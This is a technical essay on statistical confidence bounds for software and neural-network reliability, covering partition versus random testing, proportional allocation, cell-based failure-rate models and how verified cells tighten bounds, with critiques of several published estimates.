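Hamlet and Taylor used the formula to attack the confidence that testers place in a successful partition test. A claim that a program fails less than once in a million runs takes about 4.6 million successful random tests at 99% confidence. A partition test based on a specification might have 100 subdomains with one test in each. Hamlet and Taylor treat this as roughly equivalent to 100 random tests, so its success gives high confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 25. (They don't say how high. At 99% the bound is 1 in 22, and 1 in 25 corresponds to about 98%.)

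They add that no choice of partition makes up for such a gap. But the gap comes from the number of tests. 100 random tests would support the same weak claim, so the contrast is a criticism of small test sets. That criticism still matters for partition testing, whose main attraction is that a few well-chosen tests are supposed to be enough. A tester who believes that the subdomains are homogeneous will feel sure of much more than 1 in 25 after 100 successes, but the extra confidence comes from that belief, which the tests can't confirm.

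Hamlet and Taylor especially distrust release tests that testers assemble from old debugging tests, because these concentrate on small, failure-prone subdomains.

### Divide and founder

Even after thousands of successful tests, partition testing can give a poor bound on the overall failure rate if the tester assesses each cell separately. Suppose an input space has 100 cells of equal operational weight, and the tester runs 100 tests in each cell, all of which succeed. The tester wants 99% confidence in the overall bound and begins by bounding the failure rate of every cell.

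Any of these 100 bounds could be wrong, so the tester allows each an error probability of 0.01/100 = 0.0001. According to the *union bound*, the probability that at least one of them is wrong is at most the sum of the separate error probabilities, here 0.01. The bound for each cell is then

1 − 0.0001^(1/100) = 0.088

and the weighted average over all the cells is also 0.088. If the tester instead pools the results and treats them as 10,000 random tests, the bound is

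1 − 0.01^(1/10,000) = 0.00046

which is about 190 times lower.

The stricter error probability accounts for only a factor of 2. The rest of the difference arises because each bound uses only the 100 tests in its own cell, and averaging the bounds allows for every cell to fail at its maximum rate at once. A cell that fails on 8.8% of its inputs would pass 100 tests with probability 0.0001. If all 100 cells failed at that rate, the probability that every cell would pass its tests is 10^−400.

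Hamlet and Taylor call this effect "divide and founder". Partitioning replaces one problem with many harder ones, because a given level of assurance in the whole requires a higher level in every part. To match the pooled bound of 0.00046 with separate bounds, the tester would need about 20,000 successful tests in each cell, or two million in all.

Separate bounds are still appropriate for someone who cares about one particular cell. A customer who sends inputs only from that cell gets little reassurance from tests in the other 99.

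### The defect-rate model

Hamlet and Taylor made their argument in a more ambitious model, which goes back to Hamlet (1985), in *Release Testing for Probable Correctness*. Hamlet wanted to know how likely a program is to have no failures at all, including those users would rarely meet. In a large program full of special cases, good behaviour on common inputs may be no evidence about the rest, and test inputs reach some parts of the code far more easily than others. Hamlet compares this to drawing balls from an urn with a magnet. If every ball that comes out is silver-coloured, the tester has learned nothing about any brass balls in the urn, because a magnet does not attract brass.

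In the model, faults are therefore spread evenly over the program's internal states. Testers cannot sample these states evenly in practice, so Hamlet and Taylor assume even sampling when they compare random and partition testing.

They use a result from Leslie Valiant's 1984 work on machine learning. Valiant considered random draws from a collection that contains several kinds of object, and calculated how many draws it takes before any kinds that are still unseen are probably rare. In testing, the objects are runs of the program. If there are K kinds of successful run, and C(N, s) is the number of ways to choose s items out of N, then N successful tests are enough to rule out a share p of failing runs when

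Σ C(N, s) p^s (1 − p)^(N − s) ≤ α

where s runs from 0 to K − 1. For K = 1 this is the ordinary condition (1 − p)^N ≤ α. With more kinds, N grows. For a share of one in a million at 99% confidence, it is about 5 million with one kind, 19 million with 10 and 120 million with 100.

For their comparison, Hamlet and Taylor took 20 subdomains and a permitted probability of 0.001 that a failure remains hidden anywhere. Partition testing has to establish a probability p in each subdomain such that 1 − (1 − p)^20 = 0.001, so p is about 0.00005. Each subdomain counts as a separate problem with K = 1. Random testing faces the figure of 0.001 directly, but with K = 40, because a run can succeed or fail in any of the 20 subdomains. The formula gives these numbers:

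| Confidence | Random tests | Partition tests in total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 62,400 | 2,760,000 | 44 |
| 90% | 48,300 | 920,000 | 19 |
| 50% | 39,700 | 277,000 | 7 |
| 5% | 30,200 | 20,500 | 0.7 |
| 1% | 26,800 | 4,000 | 0.15 |

Most of the ratios that Hamlet and Taylor printed, which go up to 89, are twice as large, apparently because of a calculation error. Either way, partition testing needs many times more tests unless the tester accepts almost no confidence.

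Hamlet and Taylor themselves had doubts about the model. Labelling each result with the subdomain it came from changes the number of random tests required, even though the labels seem arbitrary because random testing ignores subdomains. They also doubted that anyone could draw independent samples from all the program's possible runs, because the inputs favour some patterns of execution and make others extremely hard to reach. They called the theory more questionable than the conventional one, but described its results as "provocative".

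The comparison also seems to change the meaning of p, which is the share of runs that fail in Valiant's formula but becomes the probability that a subdomain contains any failure. No number of successful tests can establish that probability without prior assumptions, because tests would almost certainly miss one failing input among billions. If p is a failure rate throughout, the standard for each subdomain is too strict. The overall failure rate of 20 equally likely subdomains is the average of their rates, not the sum, so 0.001 in each is enough for 0.001 overall. The 100-cell example avoids this problem and still shows a large loss from separate bounds.

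Hamlet's original paper allows that testing subdomains separately is sometimes worthwhile. If random inputs may almost entirely miss some subdomains, and failures are just as likely there as elsewhere, then no random sample of the whole domain, however large, gives the assurance that tests within those subdomains give. But a tester who knows little about where failures lie gets more confidence from the same number of tests by ignoring the subdomain boundaries.

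### When the tester may pool the results

Random testing would almost never put exactly 100 tests in each of 100 cells, so the pooled bound of 0.00046 needs a justification. The theorem on proportional allocation provides one. If each subdomain gets exactly its proportional share of the n tests, the probability that all of them succeed is

Π (1 − θ_i)^(n_i) ≤ (1 − θ)^n

If θ is greater than 1 − α^(1/n), the right-hand side is less than α, and so is the left-hand side. The pooled bound is therefore valid under proportional allocation for any partition and any failure rates, even if the subdomains aren't homogeneous. The weights must be right, and the tests within each subdomain must follow the operational profile.

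For the four-cell classifier, 200 successes under the proportional allocation of 120, 50, 20 and 10 give a 95% bound of 0.0149, the same as for random testing. If the tester instead runs 50 tests in each cell and bounds the cells separately, each bound gets an error probability of 0.05/4 = 0.0125. Each bound, and therefore their weighted average, is then 1 − 0.0125^(1/50) = 0.084, nearly six times as high. With separate bounds under proportional allocation, the weighted average is 0.080, which is almost as high.

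Proportional allocation gives the same bound on the failure rate as random testing, although Chen and colleagues say its bound is sharper. If failure rates differ between subdomains, proportional allocation is more likely than random testing to catch a program whose failure rate exceeds the bound. The tester can't use this advantage to reduce the bound without knowing something about the differences, because the two methods are equally good when all the rates are equal.

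### After an unequal allocation

Nair and colleagues worked out what the pooled formula bounds under other allocations. As Chen and colleagues explain, they define

ρ = 1 − Π (1 − θ_i)^(n_i/n)

so that n partition tests all succeed with probability (1 − ρ)^n. Partition testing is then equivalent to random testing of a program with failure rate ρ, and 1 − α^(1/n) is an upper confidence bound for ρ. When failure rates are small, ρ is close to Σ (n_i/n) θ_i. This is the failure rate that users would experience if they sent inputs to the subdomains in the same proportions as the tester did.

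Under proportional allocation ρ is at least θ, so a bound on ρ is also a bound on θ. Equal allocation does not guarantee this. With 50 tests in each of the four cells, ρ is 0.034 in the main version of the classifier and 0.0031 in the unfavourable variant, while θ is 0.0075 in both. A tester who reports 0.0149 as a bound on θ after this allocation may be wrong much more than 5% of the time. For example, a network that fails on 2.5% of the inputs in cell A and nowhere else has a failure rate just above the reported bound, but it passes all 200 tests with probability 0.28.

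Bishop and Povyakalo found a simple bound on θ that holds for any allocation. Since 1 − θ_i is never greater than e^(−θ_i), the probability that all the tests succeed is at most e^(−Σ n_i θ_i). The results therefore rule out, at the chosen confidence level, any combination of failure rates for which Σ n_i θ_i is greater than ln(1/α). Each term p_i θ_i of the overall failure rate equals n_i θ_i multiplied by p_i/n_i, so

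θ ≤ max(p_i/n_i) × ln(1/α)

where the maximum is over all the subdomains. With 50 tests in each of the four cells, the largest ratio is 0.60/50, for cell A, and the 95% bound is 0.036. That is less than half of the 0.084 from separate bounds, because this calculation considers all the cells together. It is still more than twice the bound under proportional allocation, which makes all the ratios equal and so gives the lowest bound for a given number of tests.

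The ratio n_i/p_i is the sampling rate from Chen and Yu's Basic Maximin Algorithm. The algorithm always adds the next test where this rate is lowest, so it also gives the best value of Bishop and Povyakalo's bound when an exact proportional allocation is impossible. A subdomain without any tests could fail on every input, so its whole weight goes into the bound.

One can also understand the result by imagining that tests are discarded until the rest match the operational profile. The 50 tests in cell A can make up 60% of a sample of about 83, so the 200 equally allocated tests are equivalent to about 83 random ones, and most of the tests in cells C and D are surplus. The suggestion to discard tests goes back to *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992), and according to Bishop and Povyakalo it had lacked a formal justification.

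Bishop and Povyakalo were mainly concerned with profiles that turn out to be wrong. In their example, 3,000 successful tests cover five types of incident, and a rare type gets six of them, or 0.2%. If real use matches the tests, the 95% bound is 0.001. If the rare type makes up 10.2% of incidents instead, and the most common type's share is ten percentage points lower, the bound rises to 0.040. With an extra 300 tests of the rare type, any such error would have raised the bound by a factor of at most 2.3. An extra 300 tests of every type would have kept the bound at 0.001 as long as no type's share was more than ten percentage points higher than expected.

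The choice of formula matters here. Bishop and Povyakalo criticise an earlier one by Ehrenberger, which multiplies ln(1/α) by Σ p_i²/n_i. This is the weighted average of the ratios p_i/n_i, where a safe bound has to use the largest. In the example with the wrong profile, it gives about 0.006 instead of 0.040. (Bishop and Povyakalo print 0.002, apparently because they left out the factor ln(1/α).)

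### Failures that cost more

A partition also lets the tester treat some failures as worse than others. *On some reliability estimation problems in random and partition testing* (Tsoukalas, Duran and Ntafos, 1993) extends the reliability model of Thayer, Lipow and Nelson to include the cost of errors, and compares random and partition testing by their upper confidence bounds on cost-weighted performance.

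Bishop and Povyakalo's argument shows how to allocate tests when failures differ in cost. If a failure in subdomain i costs c_i, the expected cost per run is Σ c_i p_i θ_i, so c_i p_i replaces p_i in the bound. The bound on the expected cost is then lowest when the tester allocates tests in proportion to weight times cost.

Suppose a mistake in cell D does 20 times as much harm as a mistake in any other cell. Weight times harm is then 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 1.00 for the four cells, and dividing 200 tests in those proportions gives about 62, 26, 10 and 102. If all the tests pass, the expected harm per input is at most about 0.03 times the harm of a mistake outside D, at 95% confidence. If the tests are divided in proportion to weight alone, D gets only ten and the bound is about 0.30. So a partition can be very useful even when no test fails, if the harms are unequal and the tester knows them.

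### Starting from prior beliefs

Miller and colleagues used a Bayesian approach, in which the tester starts with a probability distribution for the failure rate, based on prior assumptions about the software, and updates it with the results of random tests. Their formulas also account for the input distribution, so the tester can revise the estimate if that distribution changes. Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo (2020), in *Reliability assessment of service-based software under operational profile uncertainty*, later used information about partitions in a two-stage Bayesian method for input distributions that are uncertain or keep changing, and demonstrated it on real web services and invented examples.

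"Divide and founder" can also affect a Bayesian estimate. Suppose the tester initially considers every failure rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. After n successes and no failures, the expected failure rate is 1/(n + 2). For 10,000 tests of the whole domain, this is about 0.0001. If the tester instead applies the same prior to each of 100 cells and assumes that their failure rates are independent, then after 100 successes in each cell, the expected failure rate is 1/102, or about 0.01, for every cell and for the whole domain.

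The estimates differ by a factor of 100 because the tester's prior beliefs about the whole program differ. The average of 100 independent uniform failure rates is almost certain to be close to one half. A tester who gives each cell a uniform prior, which may look neutral for a single cell, has therefore in effect assumed that the program fails on roughly half of all inputs. The 100 tests in each cell have to outweigh that assumption.

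Independence alone doesn't have to lead to such a pessimistic result. Suppose the tester's prior probability that a cell's failure rate is below x is x^0.01, independently for each cell. Then each cell has an 87% chance of failing on less than one input in a million and about a 2% chance of failing on more than one in ten. After 100 successes in each cell, the expected failure rate is again about 0.0001. This prior may seem reasonable to someone who expects a few bad cells among many good ones, but successful tests alone provide little basis for choosing between it and the uniform prior.

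Assuming that the cells' failure rates are independent also means that successes in one cell are no evidence about the others. Hamlet defended a similar view for ordinary software, arguing that programmers write different parts of a program under widely varying circumstances. But if the cells share the same code, their failure rates may well rise and fall together, and a tester who assumes independence ignores evidence. The pooled confidence bound treats the failure rates as fixed numbers, so it holds whether or not they are related.

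## How do cell-based reliability models for neural networks use a partition?

Running a neural network on one more input takes almost no effort, but a person usually has to check whether its answer is right. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) reduce this checking by partitioning the input space into small cells. All the inputs in a cell should share one true label, so a single labelled input can act as the oracle for thousands of test inputs around it.

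### Five steps from data points to a failure rate

Their main example comes from a challenge set by the company Siemens Mobility. The inputs are points in a square with sides of length 1, and a network learns to sort them into two classes, which one can think of as red and green traffic lights. The method has five steps:

1. Find the smallest distance between two data points with different labels, and make the cells slightly narrower. Here the distance is 0.004013 and the cells are 0.004 wide, so there are 250 × 250 = 62,500 of them.
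2. Estimate each cell's operational weight by *kernel density estimation*, which places a bell curve on every data point and averages the curves. The weight is the density at the cell's centre times the cell's area.
3. Give each cell a label.
4. Draw inputs evenly from the cell, run the network on them, and count how many answers differ from the cell's label. Their share is the estimate of θ_i.
5. Put the estimates into θ = Σ p_i θ_i and attach an upper confidence bound.

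The choice of cell size relies on Yang and colleagues' observation that, in the image datasets they studied, images with different labels were much farther apart than the small perturbations researchers normally use to test networks. But the smallest distance between points with different labels can only shrink as points are added. In a denser dataset that Zhao and colleagues also tried, this distance was half as large, so they needed four times as many cells. They recommend monitoring it during use and redrawing the cells if it changes a lot.

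How a cell gets its label depends on the data points in it. A *normal cell* contains data points that all have the same label, and the cell takes that label. An *empty cell* contains no data points, so the network classifies a random sample of inputs from the cell, and the majority classification becomes the cell's label. A *cross-boundary cell* contains data points with different labels. Such cells should be rare if the cells are small enough, and Zhao and colleagues cautiously set their failure rate to 1.

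To get a bound, they treat all the estimated weights and failure rates as independent. The variance of the total is then

Σ [p_i² Var(θ_i) + θ_i² Var(p_i) + Var(p_i) Var(θ_i)]

where p_i and θ_i stand for the estimates. The term p_i² Var(θ_i) is the familiar variance of a stratified estimate, and the other two terms allow for uncertain weights. The 97.5% upper confidence bound is the estimate plus 1.96 standard errors.

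| Classical term | Counterpart in the cell model |
|---|---|
| Subdomain | A small cell that should have one true label |
| Operational weight p_i | Estimated density at the cell's centre times the cell's volume |
| Failure rate θ_i | Share of sampled inputs that the network labels differently from the cell |
| Oracle | The label of a data point in the cell, or the network's majority answer |
| Allocation | The same number of samples in every cell |
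| Inputs within a subdomain | Uniformly distributed |

A cell whose inputs all share one true label isn't necessarily homogeneous, because the network may still give different answers within it. In Hamlet and Taylor's perfect classes, the required answer and the program's actual answer were each constant across the class, but in a cell only the required answer is constant.

The grid's cells also don't depend on where the network is suspected to fail. Equal cells with equal numbers of tests meet Weyuker and Jeng's condition for doing at least as well as random testing, but only if the inputs are spread evenly over the square. If users send most of their inputs from one corner, giving every cell the same number of tests can be worse than random testing.

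### A narrow bound far below the test error

Zhao and colleagues present their results as preliminary demonstrations. They tried the method on the main example and on two other artificial datasets, one sparse and one dense.

| Dataset | Cells | Test error | Estimated failure rate | 97.5% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 62,500 | 0.0180 | 0.004891 | 0.004899 |
| Sparse data | 62,500 | 0.0800 | 0.008290 | 0.008319 |
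| Dense data | 250,000 | 0.0079 | 0.005249 | 0.005252 |

(The paper also lists a "variance" of 0.000004 for the main example. This must be a standard deviation, because 0.004891 + 1.96 × 0.000004 gives the printed bound. A variance of that size would give 0.0088.)

Random testing would need about 300 million labelled inputs for a standard error of 0.000004. The cell model reaches that standard error with unlabelled samples, and it avoids "divide and founder" by adding up the cells' variances instead of their separate bounds. With 1,000 samples in each of the 62,500 cells and no failures, the separate bounds would still average 0.0146.

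But the main example's test error is almost four times the upper bound. Zhao and colleagues assume that their data follow the operational profile, which would make the test error itself an unbiased estimate of θ. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Even if the test set had only 500 points, nine of them misclassified, a network with a failure rate of 0.0049 would do that badly only about once in a thousand tests.

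The estimate is probably too low, and the most likely reason seems to be voting in empty cells. This voting is like checking the triangle program by running it on several similar triangles and accepting its most common answer as correct. If the network gives the same wrong answer everywhere in an empty cell, the recorded failure rate is zero. With two classes, if the network fails on 70% of the inputs in an empty cell, the recorded rate is 30%.

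This kind of mistake is common in a two-dimensional problem, because the network's errors come mostly from misplacing the boundary between the classes. Suppose the true boundary runs straight across the square, the network's boundary runs parallel to it, and the inputs are spread evenly. An error rate of 0.018 then means that the two lines are 0.018 apart, or four and a half cells. The network misclassifies every input in most of the cells between the lines, but if those cells are empty, they all count as perfect. The only recorded failures are in the 250 or so cells that the network's boundary cuts through, where they make up a quarter of the inputs on average. The estimate would be 250 × 0.25 / 62,500 = 0.001, an eighteenth of the true rate.

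Voting should do the most harm where data are sparse, and the results fit this. The estimate is about a tenth of the test error for the sparse dataset, a quarter for the main example and two thirds for the dense dataset, although better density estimates may also have helped with the dense dataset. Zhao and colleagues assume that the network does better than random guessing in every cell. They admit that this is a strong assumption if the network performs very badly in some regions, and suggest paying people to label inputs from those regions.

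They instead explain the gap by saying that the networks in these simple problems are very *robust*, meaning that small changes to an input rarely change the answer. They say the estimate is a middle point between the test error and the unweighted average failure rate of the cells (0.0030 in the main example). But a robust network can be wrong about a whole neighbourhood. The explanation also conflicts with the paper's own rough formula, in which reliability is generalisability times robustness. If generalisability means accuracy on new data, here 0.982, then reliability can't exceed 0.982 and the failure rate can't be lower than 0.018.

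The bound also understates the random error in the weights. The weights can't be independent, because they have to add up to 1. More importantly, the bell curves in the main example have a bandwidth of 0.2, or 50 cell widths, so neighbouring cells get nearly the same error. An unweighted average of 0.0030 amounts to about 186 cells that fail completely. If these cells lie close together and the errors in their weights are perfectly correlated, the errors add up instead of averaging out, and that part of the standard error is √186, or about 14, times as large as the formula gives. Taking more samples inside the cells doesn't reduce this error or any bias in the weights.

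### More cells than tests

The number of cells in a grid grows exponentially with the number of values in an input. Each image in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 784 grey values, and each image in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures, has 3,072. The image rows below use the neighbourhoods from the later version of the model, which extend 0.3 in each direction for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-10, on a scale from 0 to 1.

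| Inputs | Values per input | Intervals per value | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a square | 2 | 250 | 62,500 |
| Points in a cube | 3 | 250 | 15.6 million |
| MNIST images | 784 | 2 | about 10^236 |
| CIFAR-10 images | 3,072 | 5 | about 10^2147 |

Nearly all the image cells contain nothing that looks like a real picture, but nobody can list the ones that do.

Proportional allocation stops working long before this point. With 10,000 tests and 62,500 equally likely cells, each cell's share is 0.16 of a test, and at least 52,500 cells get no test. If the tester picks the tested cells in advance, the untested cells could fail on every input, so they add 0.84 to any upper bound on the failure probability that assumes nothing about them. Ten thousand random tests without a failure give a 95% upper bound of 0.0003. They also miss most of the cells, but chance decides which ones, so the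 tests would probably have hit any set of failing cells with substantial total probability.

For images, Zhao and colleagues first used a *variational autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and can roughly rebuild the image from them. It compressed each MNIST image into eight numbers and each CIFAR-10 image into 16. Zhao and colleagues then divided the compressed space into cells and tested only those with the highest weights, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. MNIST has only 70,000 images, so at least 100,000 of its tested cells contained no image from the dataset.

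The untested cells also need a failure rate. Zhao and colleagues suggest testing until the chosen cells hold, say, 99% of the weight, then giving the rest either a failure rate of 1 or the average rate of the tested cells. A rate of 1 adds 0.01 to the estimate, twice the estimated failure rate of the main example. Using the average assumes that the network does as well on rare inputs as on common ones. In the main version of the four-cell classifier, a tester who skipped the rare cell D and gave it the average of the others would estimate θ at 0.0016 instead of 0.0075.

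For the image datasets, the estimated failure rates were instead too high compared with the test errors. The estimate was 0.037 for MNIST, against a test error of 0.024, and 0.23 for CIFAR-10, against 0.085. The paper gives no bounds for these estimates. It attributes the difference to a lack of robustness, since ordinary image classifiers often fail on slightly altered versions of images they classify correctly. Such failures should count only if users sometimes send images altered in this way.

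### Sampling neighbourhoods at random

Dong and colleagues gave up the grid for images. They rebuild an image from each compressed data point, treat the small neighbourhood around it as a cell, and draw k of these neighbourhoods at random. The estimate is the weighted average of their failure rates,

Σ w_i θ_i / Σ w_i

where w_i is the estimated density at the data point. Every neighbourhood surrounds a labelled image, so there are no empty cells and no votes.

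The partition now has a different statistical role. Suppose a tester draws k cells with probabilities equal to their weights and runs m tests in each. With m = 1 this is ordinary random testing. With more tests per cell it is *cluster sampling*, and the variance of the estimated failure rate is

V/k + Σ p_i θ_i(1 − θ_i)/(km)

Proportional allocation removes the part of the estimate's variance due to V, the variance of the failure rate across the cells, but that part remains in cluster sampling, however many inputs the tester tries in each cell. For the main version of the four-cell classifier, drawing a cell 20 times and running ten tests each time gives a standard error of 0.0082, compared with 0.0061 for 200 random tests. But if one label is enough for each draw, the tester needs only 20 labels, and 20 random tests give a standard error of 0.019. So the extra tests in each draw are worthwhile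 when labels are expensive. They add less as the cells become more homogeneous, because the network then keeps giving the same answer within a cell.

However, the weights in the new estimate look wrong. Dong and colleagues apparently draw the neighbourhoods with equal probability from a dataset that they assume follows the operational profile. Common inputs therefore already appear more often in the sample, and weighting them by density counts the profile twice. If the four cells of the invented classifier are equally large, the estimate uses p_i² in place of p_i, and for the main version it centres on 0.0012 instead of 0.0075.

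| Network | Test error | Estimate, Zhao and colleagues | Estimate, Dong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal training | 0.0235 | 0.037 | 0.00047 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.0212 | | 0.00018 |
| CIFAR-10, normal training | 0.085 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 0.163 | | 0.097 |

The normally trained MNIST networks in the two papers have the same training and test errors, but the newer estimate is 77 times lower than the older one and a fiftieth of the test error. Dong and colleagues seem to have included the 60,000 training images, on which the network makes fewer mistakes, but its plain error rate over all 70,000 images is still about 0.0077. Double weighting probably explains much of the remaining difference, since they describe the estimated profile for MNIST as very uneven.

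On CIFAR-10, which network looks better depends on the measure. *Adversarial training*, which uses deliberately perturbed images to make a network more robust, nearly doubled the test error but cut the estimated failure rate by more than two thirds. A buyer whose cameras produce clean pictures should probably prefer the normally trained network.

Dong and colleagues also tested the method on CORONET, a decision tree that predicts the severity of COVID-19 in cancer patients. Their estimate agreed with one from 100,000 plain random samples. Both estimates seem to use the same neighbourhoods, so their agreement supports the sampling but not the labels or the weights.

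Much of the paper is about how engineers can use such an estimate. It derives the highest acceptable failure rate for a classifier from the tolerable risk of the whole system, such as an underwater inspection robot. It also provides templates for a safety argument, in which each of the model's assumptions becomes a claim that somebody has to justify.

### Which inputs occur inside a cell?

Failures inside a cell can be extremely rare, so for images both papers use *multilevel splitting*, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones and multiplies their probabilities. Eighteen steps with a probability of 0.1 each give 10^−18. For the neighbourhood of one MNIST image, Dong and colleagues report a failure rate of about 6 × 10^−19. This rate means little unless real inputs are spread exactly uniformly through the neighbourhood, as the tester assumes.

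Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, dropped the assumption of a known distribution. They trained a second network to find the distribution of perturbations that causes the most failures, within a fixed limit on how far any pixel value may change. They tested this on a CIFAR-10 classifier, using only images that it classified correctly before perturbation. In the neighbourhoods around these images, 97.21% of the classifier's answers were correct under uniform perturbations, but only 76.29% were correct under the learned distribution.

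In smaller neighbourhoods, with a quarter of the permitted change, the failure rates were 0.3% and 3.2%, an even larger ratio. The learned distribution is deliberately pessimistic, and real noise may cause fewer failures. But an assessor with no data on the noise has little reason to report only the lower figure.

### A few large subdomains for language models

Researchers assessing language models have replaced the grid with a few large subdomains that people can recognise. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) divides tasks into domains and each domain into subdomains. Its experiments use two kinds of programming problem and two kinds of reading-comprehension question. Automatic tests or answer keys score every task directly, so there is no need to assume that neighbouring inputs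 share a label.

They also drop the assumption that all the failure rates are independent. The success rates within a domain share a prior distribution with mean μ and strength ν, where ν is a number of imaginary tests. If μ and ν were known, a subdomain with C successes in N tasks would have an expected success rate of

(C + μν)/(N + ν)

With μ = 0.85 and ν = 50, five successes in ten tasks give an estimate of 0.79, while 500 successes in 1,000 tasks give 0.52. In the full model μ and ν are uncertain, and the results from all the subdomains in a domain help to determine them. Results from other subdomains therefore affect an estimate most when the subdomain has few tests of its own. The model treats different domains, such as coding and reasoning, as independent. An assessor can also enter ranges for the prior assumptions and get a range of results.

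The weights add up to 1 by construction, but someone has to supply them. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues used the sizes of the benchmark datasets as a stand-in for real use. The choice of weights matters a great deal for GPT-4o, which answered 90.9% of the questions correctly in one reading subdomain and 55.2% in the other. The model would get ten questions in a row right about 26% of the time if 90% of a user's questions were of the easier kind, but only about 0.5% of the time if 10% were.

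Other recent work also assesses one recognisable part of the input space at a time. *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (2026) treats each usage scenario as a subdomain and measures how sensitive a model is to input changes within it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) assesses a classifier within one fixed slice of its operational profile and takes the worst case over a range of prior beliefs.

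Zhao, lead author of the original cell model, has since revised the idea of a cell in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026). The paper proposes an operational profile over "demands", such as resolving a billing dispute, and a separate distribution for the ways in which users express each demand. These variations can have large effects. In an experiment by Sclar and colleagues that Zhao cites, changing only the format of a prompt changed a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

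Zhao's warnings apply to the earlier cell models too. A small distance between two inputs doesn't prove that they make the same demand, and oracle errors can make an estimate look more precise than it is. An assessor must also avoid counting the same variation twice. For example, if test photographs from real use already contain camera noise, an assessor who adds artificial noise and treats the extra failures as a separate risk will overestimate the failure rate. Zhao presents the proposal as a research agenda, and nobody has yet tested all of it.

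## What changes when a cell is proved instead of sampled?

However many inputs a tester samples from a cell, the network may still fail on one of the others. For some cells, a program called a *verifier* can prove that the network gives every input in the cell the same label. A cell with such a proof is a *verified cell*. The proof doesn't show that the label is correct.

### The perfect-partition theorem

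Hamlet and Taylor base their argument against perfect partitions on a theorem about classes of inputs that share both an actual and a required output. (Inputs on which the program gives no output form a separate group.) A test with one arbitrary input from each class succeeds if and only if the program is correct.

If the two outputs of a class differ, the program fails on every input in that class, so the whole test can succeed only if all such classes are empty. Every input then belongs to a class whose outputs match, so the program is correct. Conversely, a correct program passes any test.

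The triangle program has four required outputs and five possible results, including no output, so pairing them gives 20 classes. The actual result matches the required output in only four of these. To run the test, the tester has to know which of the other 16 classes contain any inputs. A tester who knows that already knows whether the program is correct, so the partition is useless for testing.

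A verifier supplies half of the missing knowledge by proving that the network gives the same output for every input in a cell. Whether every input in the cell should get the same output depends on the specification, or on what the photographs show, so a proof about the network cannot establish this.

### When one label settles a cell

The faulty triangle program prints "equilateral" whenever the first two sides match. If a cell contains the four triples from 5, 5, 1 to 5, 5, 4, we can prove from the code that the program prints "equilateral" for all of them. All four are isosceles, so one correctly labelled triple is enough to show that the program is wrong on the whole cell. One label is also enough to show that the program is right on a whole cell of triples with three equal sides.

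If we extend the first cell to 5, 5, 9, the program still prints "equilateral" for every input in it, so the cell is still verified. But that answer is correct only for 5, 5, 5. If that is the only triple the tester has labelled, the program passes the test even though it fails on the other eight inputs.

Zhao and colleagues give a more extreme example, a classifier that labels every input "dog". It is perfectly robust, so a verifier could treat the entire input space as one verified cell. One labelled photo of a dog would then seem to confirm every answer.

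A proof about the network does not support the cell model's assumption that the true label is constant within a cell. It also doesn't make the vote that labels an empty cell reliable, because the vote in a verified cell is unanimous even if the network is always wrong there. But if the true label is constant, one label from a person can replace the vote.

Zhao and colleagues expect the regions that verifiers can prove to be smaller than their cells. A cautious assessor could count the unproved part of each cell as failing. This works in two dimensions, because a region 90% as wide as the cell covers 81% of it. But an MNIST image has 784 values, so a region 90% as wide covers about 10^−36 of the cell, and practically the whole cell would count as failing.

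### Extending a few tests to every input

Proofs of other properties can extend test results. In *Combining Testing and Proof to Gain High Assurance in Software*, Bishop, Bloomfield and Cyra (2013) studied an alarm unit that engineers were assessing for use in nuclear power stations. The unit's software converts a sensor reading into a measured value. The researchers showed the conversion is *monotonic*, which here means a higher reading never produces a lower value.

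They then chose test inputs for which neighbouring correct outputs were no more than 1% of the range apart. If the program gives the correct output at two neighbouring test points, then for any reading between them, both the program's output and the correct output must lie between those two values. The error therefore can't exceed 1% of the range anywhere if the program passes every test, and this takes 101 tests. Without the proof, we wouldn't know what the program does between the test points, even after thousands of tests.

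The analysis took 15 days and the testing took one day. One function was over 1,000 lines long and too complex for a complete formal proof, so Bishop and colleagues proved parts of it by hand. They still found monotonicity much easier to prove than full correctness.

A verified cell with a constant true label is a simple case of the same method, because the proof extends one result to the whole cell. Monotonicity itself is less useful with many input variables. By Bishop and colleagues' formula, 1% accuracy takes about 40,000 tests for two variables and 3 × 10^13 for five, if the output changes at most in proportion to each variable.

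When a proof is incomplete, testers also need to know how much the proof and the tests cover together. *Verification Coverage for Combining Test and Proof* calls coverage a major obstacle to combining the two methods. Operational weight is a natural measure of coverage when the goal is to bound the failure rate in use.

### A lower bound from the same number of tests

Let W be the total operational weight of the verified cells, and suppose that the network's label is correct throughout them. All the failures are then in the remaining cells. If θ_rest is the failure rate there,

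θ = (1 − W) θ_rest

The tester draws n inputs from the operational profile outside the verified cells. If they all pass, the usual zero-failure bound applies to θ_rest, so

θ ≤ (1 − W)(1 − α^(1/n))

In the main version of the four-cell classifier, the network never fails in cell A, so a verifier may be able to prove that cell. If it does, W is 0.60, and 200 passed tests in the other cells give a 95% bound of 0.0059 instead of 0.0149. Without the proof, the tester would need about 500 passed tests to get the same bound.

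The new bound would be false for this network, because the true failure rate of 0.0075 is above it. But the network would rarely pass the tests. It fails on 1.9% of the inputs outside A, so 200 tests there find a failure 98% of the time, compared with 78% for 200 tests drawn at random from all inputs.

In the unfavourable variant, a verifier could prove B, C and D instead. All 200 tests would then go to A, with a 92% chance of finding a mistake. Proofs therefore help in both variants, whereas equal allocation helped in one and did harm in the other. Chen and Yu's theorem that only proportional allocation is universally safe applies to a tester who knows nothing about where the failures are. A proved cell is known to contain no failures, so moving tests out of it carries no risk.

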